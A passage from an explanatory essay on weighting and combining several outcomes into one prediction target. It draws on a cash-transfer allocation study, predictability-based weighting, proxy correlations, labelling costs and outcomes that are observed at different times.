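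Nwankwo and colleagues then compared allocation rules trained on each kind of estimate, scoring them by weighting the raw outcomes of 828 new households. The rule from separate regressions scored 0.180, the rule from the joint model 0.144 and the rule from raw outcomes −0.224. The standard deviations are between 10 and 12. If they describe the spread across households, each score is an average with a standard error of about 0.4, and the differences are too small to rank the three rules with any confidence. The scores fit the researchers' conclusion that their methods are consistently better than no denoising, but the case study gives little reason to prefer joint denoising to separate regressions. The joint model did have a clear advantage in their simulations, especially in small samples, but they had generated the five outcomes from two hidden factors, so the model's assumption was true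 by design.

### Where the weights come from

The ways of setting weights differ in the data they need and in what gives an outcome more influence.

| Method | Data needed | An outcome gets more weight if |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | None | People think it matters more |
| Equal weights | The average and spread of each outcome | (never) |
| Principal components | Correlations between the outcomes | It follows the main pattern in the data |
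| Fitting to a long-term outcome | Records of both early and long-term outcomes | It helps predict the long-term outcome |
| Fitting for predictability | Features and outcomes | The features predict it well |

Weights learned from past A/B tests belong in the fourth row, although they come from experiments instead of people. Policymakers can also put off choosing weights. *Policy learning for many outcomes of interest* (Rehill, 2022) builds a Pareto frontier of rules for allocating cash transfers in Morocco, so that policymakers can see the trade-offs before they choose a rule.

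Benkeser, Mertens and colleagues (2018), in *A machine learning-based approach for estimating and testing associations with multivariate outcomes*, developed a method for the last row. They look for non-negative weights, adding up to one, that make the combined outcome $Y_w$ as easy as possible to predict:

$$R^2(w) = 1 - \frac{E\big[(Y_w - \hat Y_w)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y_w)}, \qquad Y_w = \sum_k w_k\, z^{(k)}$$

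$R^2$ is the share of the combined outcome's variance that the prediction $\hat Y_w$ explains. The researchers train a model for each outcome on part of the data, choose the weights that give the highest $R^2$ on data the models have not seen, and measure the final $R^2$ on data used in neither step. Without these precautions, an outcome whose model had memorised the training data would get too much weight. These precautions add computing time. With ten-fold cross-validation at each level, the researchers have to fit every candidate model 1,000 times per outcome, or 175 times with a shortcut.

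They tried the method on 2,166 children from Cebu in the Philippines, using data from birth to age two to predict scores on school tests taken in 1994. The $R^2$ was 0.24 for mathematics, 0.31 for English and 0.23 for Cebuano. The fitted combination reached 0.32, only 0.01 more than English alone, compared with 0.30 for equal weights and 0.28 for principal components.

A combined target can have a high $R^2$ for a good reason, which is that averaging outcomes reduces their noise. In one of their simulations, three outcomes share most of their predictable part but have independent noise. The features explain 60% of the variance of each outcome and 81% of the variance of their average. The most predictable combination is also the least noisy one, as in the example of the school that averages several tests.

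With unrelated outcomes, the method goes wrong. If the outcomes are uncorrelated, and so are their predictions, the formula becomes

$$R^2(w) = \frac{\sum_k w_k^2\, R_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

where $R_k^2$ is the figure for outcome $k$ alone. This is an average of the separate figures, so the highest value comes from giving all the weight to the easiest outcome. The students who drifted towards predictable targets did so gradually and by hand, whereas this method would go straight to the end.

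The weights also depend on which features the developers have. When Benkeser and colleagues removed a feature that helped predict only the first of the three simulated outcomes, the best weights changed from one third each to 0.24, 0.38 and 0.38, although the importance of the outcomes had not changed. This is harmless for their main purpose, testing whether a set of features is related to any of the outcomes. But if the weights were used in a target for deciding who gets help, a hospital could change its priorities by dropping a question from a form.

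### What more outcome data cannot settle

Suppose one official thinks food matters four times as much as savings, and another thinks the reverse. A survey of 4 million households would show more precisely than a survey of 4,000 how food and savings vary together and how well the features predict them. But neither survey would give a reason to prefer one official's weights over the other's, because neither records how much each outcome should count.

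Outcome data can answer a narrower question. If three proxies measure the same hidden factor and their errors are unrelated, their correlations reveal how good each one is:

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first two proxies, and $\lambda_1$ is the correlation between the first proxy and the factor. With $r_{12} = 0.72$, $r_{13} = 0.63$ and $r_{23} = 0.56$, the three proxies have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with the factor, and developers could reasonably give the first one the most weight. But the formula cannot show that the factor is the goal. For example, if all three measures depended on access to care, the factor would partly reflect that access.

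To learn the weights from data, somebody has to measure the goal more directly in at least some cases. Doctors could read the full files of 400 patients and rate each one's need for help, and the hospital could then fit a weighted sum of its recorded outcomes to the ratings. With uncorrelated, standardised outcomes and ratings that scatter around the fit with a standard deviation of 1, each weight would have a standard error of about 0.05. If two outcomes had a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their weights would rise to about 0.11. A few hundred careful ratings can therefore be enough to estimate a few weights, though the accuracy of the weights also depends on the doctors' judgement.

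### The cost of labels

Careful ratings are expensive. Chang and colleagues explain that researchers take labels from test results because reading charts across a large patient database can cost too much. A joint target needs a label for each outcome, but this does not always multiply the cost.

When people rate language-model answers, as in the HelpSteer data, they have to read an answer before scoring any of its qualities. If reading takes two minutes and each score another 20 seconds (invented figures), one score takes 140 seconds and five take 220, or 57% more. In the time needed to give five scores to each of 1,000 answers, raters could give one score to each of 1,571. Collecting all five scores from one rater may make them less accurate, because a rater who likes an answer may mark it up on everything, so that the scores share an error. Having a different rater score each quality would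 reduce this problem, but every rater would have to read the answer.

Prediction combination, unlike label combination, doesn't need every case to be labelled for every outcome, so developers can also buy more labels for the outcomes that matter most. Suppose two outcomes have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and are equally noisy and equally expensive to label. Splitting 1,000 labels 800 to 200 makes the variance of the weighted average about a quarter lower than splitting them evenly.

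### Outcomes that arrive at different times

A hospital knows a month after discharge whether a patient has been readmitted, but it has to wait a year to learn whether the patient survived the year. To combine the two labels properly, it can use only patients discharged at least a year ago.

Using recent patients as soon as their label is certain would cause the same bias as in the table of half-known outcomes, but more severely. Suppose the label is "returned within a month or died within a year". Among patients who left two months ago, only those who returned within a month or have since died have certain labels, and all of these are "yes". If the hospital has just introduced a new drug, most patients on it will be recent, and a model trained on these labels may associate the drug with a high risk of return or death. Pham and colleagues describe a related problem in cancer trials whose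 outcome is either tumour growth or death. When participants stop attending, a public register may still show who died, but nobody knows whether the survivors' tumours grew.

Separate models avoid most of the delay. The hospital can train a model of returns on patients who left up to a month ago, and a model of deaths on those who left at least a year ago. For a weighted sum, it adds the two predictions. For the "or" rule, it can train the second model only on patients who did not return, and combine the two as

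$$\Pr(\text{either}) = \Pr(\text{return}) + \big(1 - \Pr(\text{return})\big)\,\Pr(\text{death} \mid \text{no return})$$

The first part then reflects current care, while the second still reflects the care that patients received a year or more ago.
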